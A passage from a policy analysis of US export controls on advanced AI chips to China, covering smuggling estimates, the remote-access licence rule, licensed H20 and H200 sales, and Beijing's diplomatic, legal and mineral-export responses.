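These estimates depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. At $30,000 a chip, the Supermicro figure would rise to about 83,000, and at $80,000 it would fall to about 31,000. The rows can't be added together because the cases may overlap, and they leave out any undetected smuggling. Tens of thousands of chips probably reached China, and a number in the hundreds of thousands is possible but unproven.

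If the Supermicro charges are true, even those 50,000 chips would matter. They are only about one per cent of the 4.6 million that Harithas counted in China, but in one place they would make a large training cluster.

### Licences for rented computing power

Smuggling chips was already illegal, but renting them mostly was not, or at least lawyers disagreed about it. BIS set out to change this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule treats companies from Macau and the other embargoed countries in the same way.

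The threshold is roughly 758 H100s (12 million divided by 15,824), or 95 servers of eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS counts together data centres that work as a single pool.

A company that rented 758 H100s, just under the threshold, could run and adapt models but could hardly train a leading one. A training run that takes three months on 50,000 H100s would take more than 16 years on 758. But a military project that needs 320 H100s, or about 5 million TPP, would fall well below the threshold. Other rules on military customers may still apply, but the new licence requirement is aimed at the large commercial laboratories.

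BIS will decide licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean BIS will be open to granting some licences, which is softer than the 2022 presumption of denial. But BIS hasn't explained what it will consider, so a Chinese company doesn't know what would earn it a licence. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

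Private companies must do much of the checking. Before selling, an exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether people or companies in China own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" also includes being aware of a high probability of such use, so an exporter can have it even when the data centre answers.

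According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may also be necessary when a third-country customer uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. This requirement partly replaces the control on model weights, which BIS abolished along with most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule can also cover chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner who starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold would need authorisation.

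BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where advanced chips need a licence whoever the buyer is. It said these five presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there, but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption makes some security sense because American courts can reach these companies more easily, but it also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local competitors.

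The Diffusion Rule would have capped the United Arab Emirates' chip imports, but since July 2026 BIS has applied a presumption of approval to licence applications for exports there, and some approved companies need no licence at all. Washington now bargains with each country separately instead of offering all of them the same terms. It also relies more on threats. The Diffusion Rule offered governments up to twice as many chips if they gave security assurances, while countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule may, according to Mint, face import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the export rules.

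### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can still rent any number of chips abroad for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts to show each user. The data centre must use those chips only for these systems, and BIS must receive a report. BIS requires that the systems be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting such items. The Commerce Department said these systems don't pose the same national security risks as other AI.

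The exemption for recommendation systems is good evidence against the claim that Washington simply wants to stop China's growth. Recommendations are central to the business of Chinese shopping and social media companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A government seeking economic containment would be unlikely to exempt one of the most profitable commercial uses of AI. The exemption also ties the control to how the chips are used, which the 2022 rule did not do for hospitals or video companies.

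But the exemption doesn't separate military uses from civilian ones. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s to design medicines, translate books or teach children still needs a licence. Such work is nearly all civilian, but it stays restricted because it uses general-purpose models, or chips that could train them. The exemption therefore fits the aim of slowing China's development of the most capable AI, which is narrower than containment and broader than arms control.

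The security judgement behind the exemption is also open to question. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly for fear that Beijing could influence what Americans see. Officials could answer that influence through an app and a better military model are different dangers, and that renting chips in Malaysia hardly affects the first. The exemption is also commercially attractive, because it lets foreign data centres keep some of their largest customers and lets Nvidia keep selling to those data centres. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, so the exemption's safety depends on whether anyone would notice the switch.

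### What BIS can verify

BIS may first have to defend its right to control rented computing power. WilmerHale had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but BIS issued its rule under the existing law. BIS can argue that it is still regulating chips by attaching conditions to their use, and a court may have to decide whether that is enough.

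The agency's commitment to the rule is also uncertain. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

BIS has reasonably good information about the first sale of a chip. Licence applications list the recipient and the number of chips, and an official can visit a data centre to check that the servers are there. Later movements are harder to track. For example, under the Diffusion Rule, BIS planned to count chips against each country's cap using the purchase orders attached to licence applications, and to stop counting chips that their owners had lost, damaged or resold. If an owner had reported a smuggled chip as lost, another could have been imported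 under the cap.

Remote use is even harder to check, because no goods cross a border and the building looks the same whoever rents the machines. Electricity records help a little. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which could expose a large group of missing or undeclared chips. But an H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so 758 of them use around half a megawatt before cooling, or about 0.5 per cent of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. A power meter also can't show which customer is using the electricity.

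BIS therefore depends on what companies tell it. It now says that an older part of the rules has always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese, and it has told companies that misread that part to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim contestable. The presumption of knowledge gives honest exporters a strong reason to ask questions, because they can lose the sale if a data centre does not answer. It will work best on large companies that need to keep doing business in America and worst on companies set up for a single deal. BIS now has to monitor data-centre tenants as well as shipments, and it was slow to act even against an established supplier such as Sitonholy.

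If companies comply, BIS will gradually build a record of which Chinese firms rent large amounts of computing power abroad, and where. That record would help negotiators if the two governments ever agreed to limit computing power. But it would not cover data centres in China or those of the American government, and Beijing would have no way to check it.

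## The sale of H20 and H200 chips to China under licence

While BIS was working out how to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, the Trump administration was deciding which chips they could buy directly. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then licensed the far more powerful H200. Because officials had to weigh security against money and trade, these decisions are better evidence of American aims than most official statements.

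### The H20 and the 15 per cent

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the limits of the 2023 rule. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the US government had blocked its sale to China anyway, and that it would take a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). A trade war was escalating at the time. China, which supplies about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, had stopped exporting them and made exporters apply for licences. By late May Washington had also restricted chip design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals.

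Both governments then backed down. Washington eased the controls on software and aircraft parts, and officials said they needed such agreements to get China to ease its restrictions on rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and defence companies use. In July the administration said it would also license sales of the H20 to China. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher whom Gordon interviewed, saw this as part of the same truce.

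The revenue share came afterwards, in August, when Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in exchange for licences. Wang thought this was an add-on to raise revenue. It can't have raised much. According to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the third-quarter earnings call that the H20 had brought in only about $50 million, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million. Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

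Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objects that a levy does nothing to reduce a security risk. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell, Washington should have kept the ban. The article concedes that the H20 was unlikely to change much for Chinese AI, so lifting the ban could be defended as correcting a mistake, but the payment is much harder to defend. Washington had persuaded the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept costs by arguing that the controls were about security, and Chatham House expected such requests to be less credible in future.

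The historian Chris Miller told Gordon that the backlash would probably discourage any further weakening of the controls, but four months later Trump offered China the H200, a much better chip than the H20.

### The H200 offer and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. BIS followed in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips already on sale in America. To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things:

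- The chip's processing power (TPP) is below 21,000, and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- The sale won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total exports of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale, measured in TPP.
- The chips are not for military or intelligence users, weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List, and none of these will have remote access to them.
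- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States.

Trump imposed the 25 per cent separately from these conditions, as an import tariff, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), although some news reports describe it as one of the conditions. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why he taxed imports instead. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from abroad. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where they incur the tariff, before they can go to China.

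The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, industry and government, so the tax falls mostly on chips passing through the United States. It also rules out "drawback", the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Its stated reason is that the United States depends too heavily on imported chips. That is a strange reason to tax chips bound for China, since they do not add to that dependence, and none of the proclamation's thirteen opening paragraphs mentions China.

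### How much more powerful the H200 is

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, which BIS had banned from China, but its memory is faster. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications and also includes the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which remained banned.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Allowed under licence since 2025 |
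| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 has about 6.7 times the processing power of the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster, so the difference matters most for training models. The H20 was already good at running trained ones. BIS probably set the processing-power ceiling at 21,000 to admit the MI325X, which falls just below it, and nothing in the rule connects that number to a military danger.

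In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, the approved chips would amount to more than seventeen times the 50,000 that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let Poland or India import under ordinary licences by the end of 2027.

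### From approval to delivery

Very few of these chips reached China in the first half of the year. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten companies had permission to buy but had received nothing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, still spoke of "minimal exports".

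By then the main obstacle was Beijing's own import licensing. In August Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips that the US had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue.

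Nvidia has not said how many chips that was. It would be 80,000 at $30,000 each or 48,000 at $50,000 each, roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the approved number. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which fits this estimate. But according to the same report, about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. Those would be worth $18 billion even at $30,000 each, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the figure is too high.

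On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" to China licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that she gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions had already limited the business, and Nvidia was in political trouble at home. Its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier during a board investigation into his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation over possible smuggling. News reports said that American intelligence suspected the former executive of spying for China. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

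The American policy has not changed since. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't anticipate any change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. So in late 2026 the Chinese government and Nvidia were holding back sales that Washington was willing to license.

The committee's figures also raised doubts about how carefully BIS had chosen the buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

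The criticism needs some qualification, because only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS also approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted. That matches the cap per buyer that officials had reportedly been considering, though Tencent got twice as many. But the January rule does not mention the Pentagon's list, so two US government departments were using different definitions of a military company.

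### Keeping China a step behind

Officials have defended the sales with two theories. The older one, that the chips sold to China are generations old, resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. The administration makes this argument in Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), and so far it has allowed only older chips. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed.

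This policy is a little closer to arms control than "as large of a lead as possible" was, because it sets a level that a buyer can know in advance. Under the January rule, China may receive five units of H200 computing power for every ten that go to American customers, similar to the ratio of six tons of battleships to ten that Japan accepted in 1922. The resemblance is limited, because Japan agreed to its ratio and the treaty also limited American battleships and counted whole fleets. BIS counts one product at a time, and American companies can buy as many newer chips as they like.

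The theory's weakness is that a chip's age is a poor guide to what its owner can do with it. When Trump made his offer, the H200, a Hopper chip, was one generation old. Research by the think tank IFP, cited by Asianet Newsable, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on Hopper chips. A buyer can also compensate for older chips by using more of them. Tencent's 150,000 chips would exceed the roughly 100,000 that Harithas gave for the largest American training runs of 2025.

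Defenders of the sales can answer that American companies have since moved on, and that by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best. That gap protects the American lead, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about a particular military use, because a model good enough to find flaws in an opponent's software is still dangerous after an American company trains a better one.

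### Keeping Chinese developers dependent

The other theory is that sales keep China reliant on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025, in remarks that Gordon quotes, that the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Programmers write AI software for a particular make of chip, and moving it to another takes time and money. As long as Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, they give Huawei less revenue and less practice in fixing its products. Bessent added that he didn't want Huawei to set the standard in other countries, and Huang made a similar argument for years.

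Fear of competition from Huawei was reportedly the deciding reason for allowing the sale. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. The officials also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On this reasoning, Washington would give up little by selling an older chip if Huawei was about to match American products anyway.

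Both claims seem to overstate Huawei's strength. Its system reached that performance by linking 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Its later target for its main new chip was about 750,000 units, probably too few to meet demand. This matters for the theory because, if Huawei can sell everything it makes, H200s add to the Huawei chips in Chinese data centres instead of replacing them. China then gains computing power without weakening Huawei.

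The theory is right about the developers. Chinese companies chose to ask for millions of American chips, including 950,000 for Alibaba, rather than wait for Huawei's. But Beijing decides how many they may import. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* cites a report that Chinese regulators were considering making companies show that they were also investing in Chinese chips. Such a rule would tie purchases from Nvidia to support for Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

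Chinese companies will also depend on US chips only if the supply is reliable. Washington stopped H20 sales to China without warning in 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 a year and a half later. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to under 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. A company that keeps losing its supply has good reason to look for another supplier, even if it likes the product. Washington could use China's dependence as leverage only by threatening to cut off the chips, and each threat would weaken that dependence.

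The two theories also conflict. Staying a step ahead requires Washington to keep the limit on chip performance low, but competing with Huawei requires offering better chips than Huawei does, and so raising the limit whenever Huawei improves. Kessler's remark that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), is compatible with either theory. Under both, competition between chipmakers sets the limit, with little regard to the Chinese military.

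The sales are evidence against the charge of containment, at least as a description of policy since mid-2025. A government that wanted to stop China's AI industry from growing would not license 879,000 chips for it. Lutnick's theory depends on that industry growing as a customer. This is still an economic aim, and Beijing has little reason to welcome it.

### What Washington received

Washington's decision to trade away a control doesn't by itself show that the control was never arms control. The United States also made concessions to get the Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in return it got limits on weapons.

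Washington got rare earths and a little money in return for allowing H20 sales to China. Rare earths have military value because defence companies need magnets made from them. The exchange was a truce in which each side stopped withholding something the other needed. It left both armed forces better supplied and didn't limit what either could do with AI.

The tariff was the most visible return from the H200 sales. If it applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion in autumn sales would have yielded about $600 million. The actual amount was probably lower, since customs value is often below the final price. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had warned after the H20 deal that American security principles would look "negotiable for the right fee". Jennifer Lind, who co-wrote *Hard Then, Harder Now*, told Gordon that decisions about what to ban were no longer based on careful calculations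 about Chinese military power.

The licensed sales are bad for a system of supplier denial, which needs consistency. Their effect on a negotiated limit is more mixed. The H20 deal showed that China can win relief from the controls, which nothing in the 2022 rule suggested. But Beijing also learned that the way to win relief is to withhold minerals, and that Washington will not ask for military restraint in return.

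The January rule did impose one limit on military AI, though it applies to companies. If a Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't give military users or weapons developers remote access to any algorithm trained on the licensed chips. The buyer also needs BIS's approval to transfer the weights of such models to anyone not named in the licence. No earlier chip rule dealt so directly with the problem of the Chinese army adapting a commercial model. Read literally, the rule would stop Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes its Qwen models, from publishing one it had trained on licensed H200s.

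BIS would probably struggle to enforce this condition. An inspector can count servers, but a finished model doesn't show which chips trained it, and a company with H200s, smuggled H100s and Huawei chips could claim to have used whichever was convenient. The condition doesn't cover buyers that keep their chips for their own use. The main penalty for a Chinese company would be losing future shipments, and that threat weakened when Nvidia stopped shipping.

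Chinese companies gave feedback on the proposed licence conditions, according to testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a summary of the testimony that the House committee released in December 2026. Early that year, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia the proposed conditions, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others. The companies suggested changes, and Teter explained their position to American officials on a call. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the changes. The department says that consulting applicants is normal practice and that the final conditions protected national security.

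Members of Congress treated this as a scandal, and Nvidia, as the seller, was certainly a poor choice of messenger. But arms control also requires hearing what the other side can accept. The Chinese government, which could have made commitments about its own army, took no part, and the United States did not offer to limit anything in return.

A commitment of that kind came up at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by advanced AI, and that such systems should not act alone in major military actions. He did not present the agreement as a condition of chip sales. The administration had approved the H200 sales months earlier without asking for any such promise, and Nvidia had already stopped shipping the chip when he spoke.

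## How Beijing describes the controls and answers them

Chinese ministries have described the chip rules as an attack on China's economy, and Beijing has responded mostly with economic measures: a trade complaint, restrictions on minerals, and limits on what Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia. Beijing also makes an argument about arms control, but mainly at the United Nations.

### The official charges

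On 8 October 2022, the day after BIS announced the first chip rule, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony and suppress Chinese companies. She said the United States could not hold back China's development. When BIS tightened the rule a year later, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington kept stretching the concept of national security.

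Officials were still using this language on 17 November 2026, when the commerce ministry replied to the remote-access rule released the day before. The ministry accused Washington of *fanhua*, or over-generalising, the concept of national security, and of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to the Chinese text carried by National Business Daily. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun went further the same day. He called the American practices economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, the state news agency Xinhua reports in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

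Guo used both "coercion" and "suppression," which are different policies. A government that coerces stops when it gets what it wants, while one that suppresses an industry has no reason to stop. The 2022 rule is closer to suppression because Washington attached no demand to it. "Coercion" suits the American treatment of third countries, such as the threat of tariffs on those that tolerate evasion. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction concerns how far American law reaches, so it would stand even if the rules had a purely military purpose.

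Beijing's charge that Washington stretches the concept of national security is the most relevant to whether the controls are arms control, because it implies that a narrower control could be legitimate. Article 48 of China's own export control law, passed in 2020, lets the government take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security and interests. So when Chinese officials accuse Washington of abuse, they are also citing the legal condition for retaliation.

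Neither statement of 17 November mentions the Chinese army. The ministries neither denied that the army uses American chips nor offered to keep chips from it, which leaves the main American argument unanswered. Their silence is not an admission, because an assurance would concede that Washington may decide which Chinese buyers can have chips.

The commerce ministry also made its threat conditional. In the English version, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), it asked for a return to consultation and promised countermeasures if Washington were to "insist on going its own way". The timing probably encouraged this restraint. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Xi was about to host Trump and that officials from the largest economies were expected to hold a first dialogue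 on AI safety.

### A right to civilian technology

China began making its arms control argument before the chip rules existed. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution expresses concern about undue restrictions on exporting materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and urges governments to promote this trade while still meeting their non-proliferation obligations. It is not binding, but China has kept returning to it. Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control research centre at a state institute in Beijing, writes in an article reposted by Pan African News (2025) that the General Assembly has adopted it three times.

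Xi Jinping applied a similar idea to AI in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced on 18 October 2023, a day after BIS released its second chip rule. Under the initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. It also calls for major countries to be prudent and responsible in using AI for military purposes, but it does not suggest that a country should receive more technology because its army has accepted limits.

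*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, brings these themes together. In it, the government accuses "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science and technology "in the name of nonproliferation". The passage doesn't mention the United States or chips, but it attacks a "small yard with high fences" mentality, almost the same phrase Sullivan had used for his own policy. The government also repeats the commerce ministry's charge that others abuse national security and export controls.

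This is the closest the main Chinese texts come to discussing the chip controls as arms control, and even here Beijing treats such restrictions as a misuse of non-proliferation. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025), published in the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*, Sabine Mokry notes that the white paper extends China's arms control agenda to AI and technology governance, and takes this as a sign that Beijing wants to shape the emerging rules. The Indian research institute Takshashila thinks Beijing is addressing both the major powers and the developing world. Its *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) describes how Beijing presents access to sensitive technology as a "development right".

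Beijing's argument starts from existing treaties that restrict weapons while protecting peaceful uses of the same technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar protections for civilian science and trade. Beijing argues that if states keep a right to peaceful use even of uranium and dangerous chemicals, they should keep it for technologies that no treaty restricts. In its view, a government may limit exports to meet obligations that states have accepted together, but a small group of suppliers has no authority to create new limits for everyone else.

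The argument is weakest where it generalises from treaty rights to AI chips. The treaty rights came with duties, and no treaty sets duties for the owners of AI chips. A right to use a technology also doesn't oblige any particular country to sell it. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree among themselves on what to withhold and on what conditions. An argument about developing countries also fits China awkwardly, since its AI industry is second only to the American one.

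Beijing has a stronger argument when it asks what a civilian buyer must do to qualify. A state that wants reactor fuel can admit inspectors, but the 2022 chip rule gave a Chinese hospital no comparable way to prove that its use was civilian. China can also show that it accepts inspections of commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules apply to all members. According to the white paper, it had received 701 inspections under the convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. That is more than any other country, partly because China has declared the most facilities.

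The white paper offers less support for numerical limits. On nuclear weapons, Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, and it thinks each state should decide for itself how much to reveal. It considers openness about intentions more useful at present than openness about numbers. China has not announced a similar policy on compute, but if its negotiators carried these positions over to chips, they would ask the United States to cut first and would resist a count of China's own chips.

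### Scholars and executives

Chinese experts mostly work within the official line but stress different parts of it. Guo Xiaobing, writing about the white paper, wants non-proliferation duties balanced against the right to peaceful use, and so treats the problem as one for diplomacy to solve. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, sounds less hopeful. He called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest meeting between Trump and Xi that year, but told Bloomberg it would not change Washington's basic choice to compete with China (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

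Zhu's view and the commerce ministry's have different implications for negotiation. The ministry says the remote-access rule departs from what the two leaders agreed, which implies that Washington could return to the agreement. If Zhu is right, the summits only manage the rivalry, and China should expect more controls however friendly the two leaders are.

Industry leaders disagree about how much the chip ban hurts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has called it his company's main problem. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told *People's Daily* in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips. He admitted that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones but said the company could compensate with mathematics and by linking many chips together. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, was more worried about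 buying American chips than about losing them. He warned in September 2025 that Asian countries' reliance on Nvidia's design could be lethal for the region.

Their businesses explain some of this. Liang buys chips, while Huawei sells them and gains customers when Nvidia can't deliver. Executives also change what they say as events unfold. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, reassured investors in May 2025 that the company had enough chips for several more generations of models. By November, Tencent was citing chip supply as a reason for spending less than planned.

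Chinese leaders' private beliefs are hard to infer from this evidence. Censors restrict what scholars may publish, and Zhou Mi, whom state media often quote on trade, works at a research academy under the commerce ministry. Officials' repetition of the same charge for four years is good evidence that the policy is settled, but it reveals little about what they think of the military danger. An executive's admission of a shortage is more informative because it contradicts the official message that the controls can't hold China back, though he may be lobbying for relief.

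No public text settles whether China's leadership would accept a mutual limit on compute. Diplomatic statements can't prove that it believes the controls are meant to contain China, since the accusation would be useful even if it were insincere. The things Beijing has been willing to give up are better evidence, and they are fairly well documented.

### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

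China's first formal answer was a legal challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 12 December 2022 it requested consultations with the United States, the first stage of a WTO dispute. It argued that the chip rule broke WTO rules that ban export restrictions and require members to treat each other alike. The United States agreed to talk but said the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security.

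The legal question was close to the one about arms control. The main trade treaty lets a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests in a few situations. One is a "war or other emergency in international relations". Another is trade in arms, or in other goods when they are traded directly or indirectly "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that governments can't simply declare that the exception applies. If a panel had heard the chip case, the United States might have had to explain how sales to Chinese internet companies helped supply the military.

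China's WTO complaint stayed at the consultation stage for at least two years after it was filed, without a hearing. Winning would have brought China little, because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019. A losing government could therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. Three days before China filed, another panel had rejected the US argument that national security justified its steel tariffs, and the United States had refused to comply with the ruling.

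China also had reasons not to press the point. In 2014 it had lost a WTO case over its own limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in products such as powerful magnets. To restrict mineral exports again, it would need the security exception itself, and a narrow reading of that exception would bind both countries.

### Minerals in answer to chips

In 2023 Beijing began to restrict mineral exports, using its position in mining and refining much as Washington had used its position in chips. The timing of most of these restrictions suggests that they were a response to US controls, even where the commerce ministry gave another reason.

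| Foreign step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Dutch government publishes its controls on chipmaking tools | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023: BIS releases its second chip rule | 20 October 2023: licences for more types of graphite |
| 2 December 2024: BIS restricts memory and lists 140 companies | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States |
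| 2 April 2025: Trump announces worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: BIS extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: much wider controls on rare earths |
| 16 November 2026: BIS releases the remote-access rule | 17 November 2026: threat of countermeasures |

China's first steps were mild. It required licences to export gallium and germanium to any destination, and exports resumed after a pause. Its December 2024 notice applied only to the United States. According to the Chinese text reprinted by Guangxi News, the first clause bans exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, China will in principle not license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to any American buyer, and will apply stricter checks to graphite.

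These materials matter because China dominates their production. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's basic gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. Reuters reported in 2025 that American imports of antimony products from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban, which suggests that Chinese material was still reaching the United States through third countries, a problem BIS also faces with its own controls.

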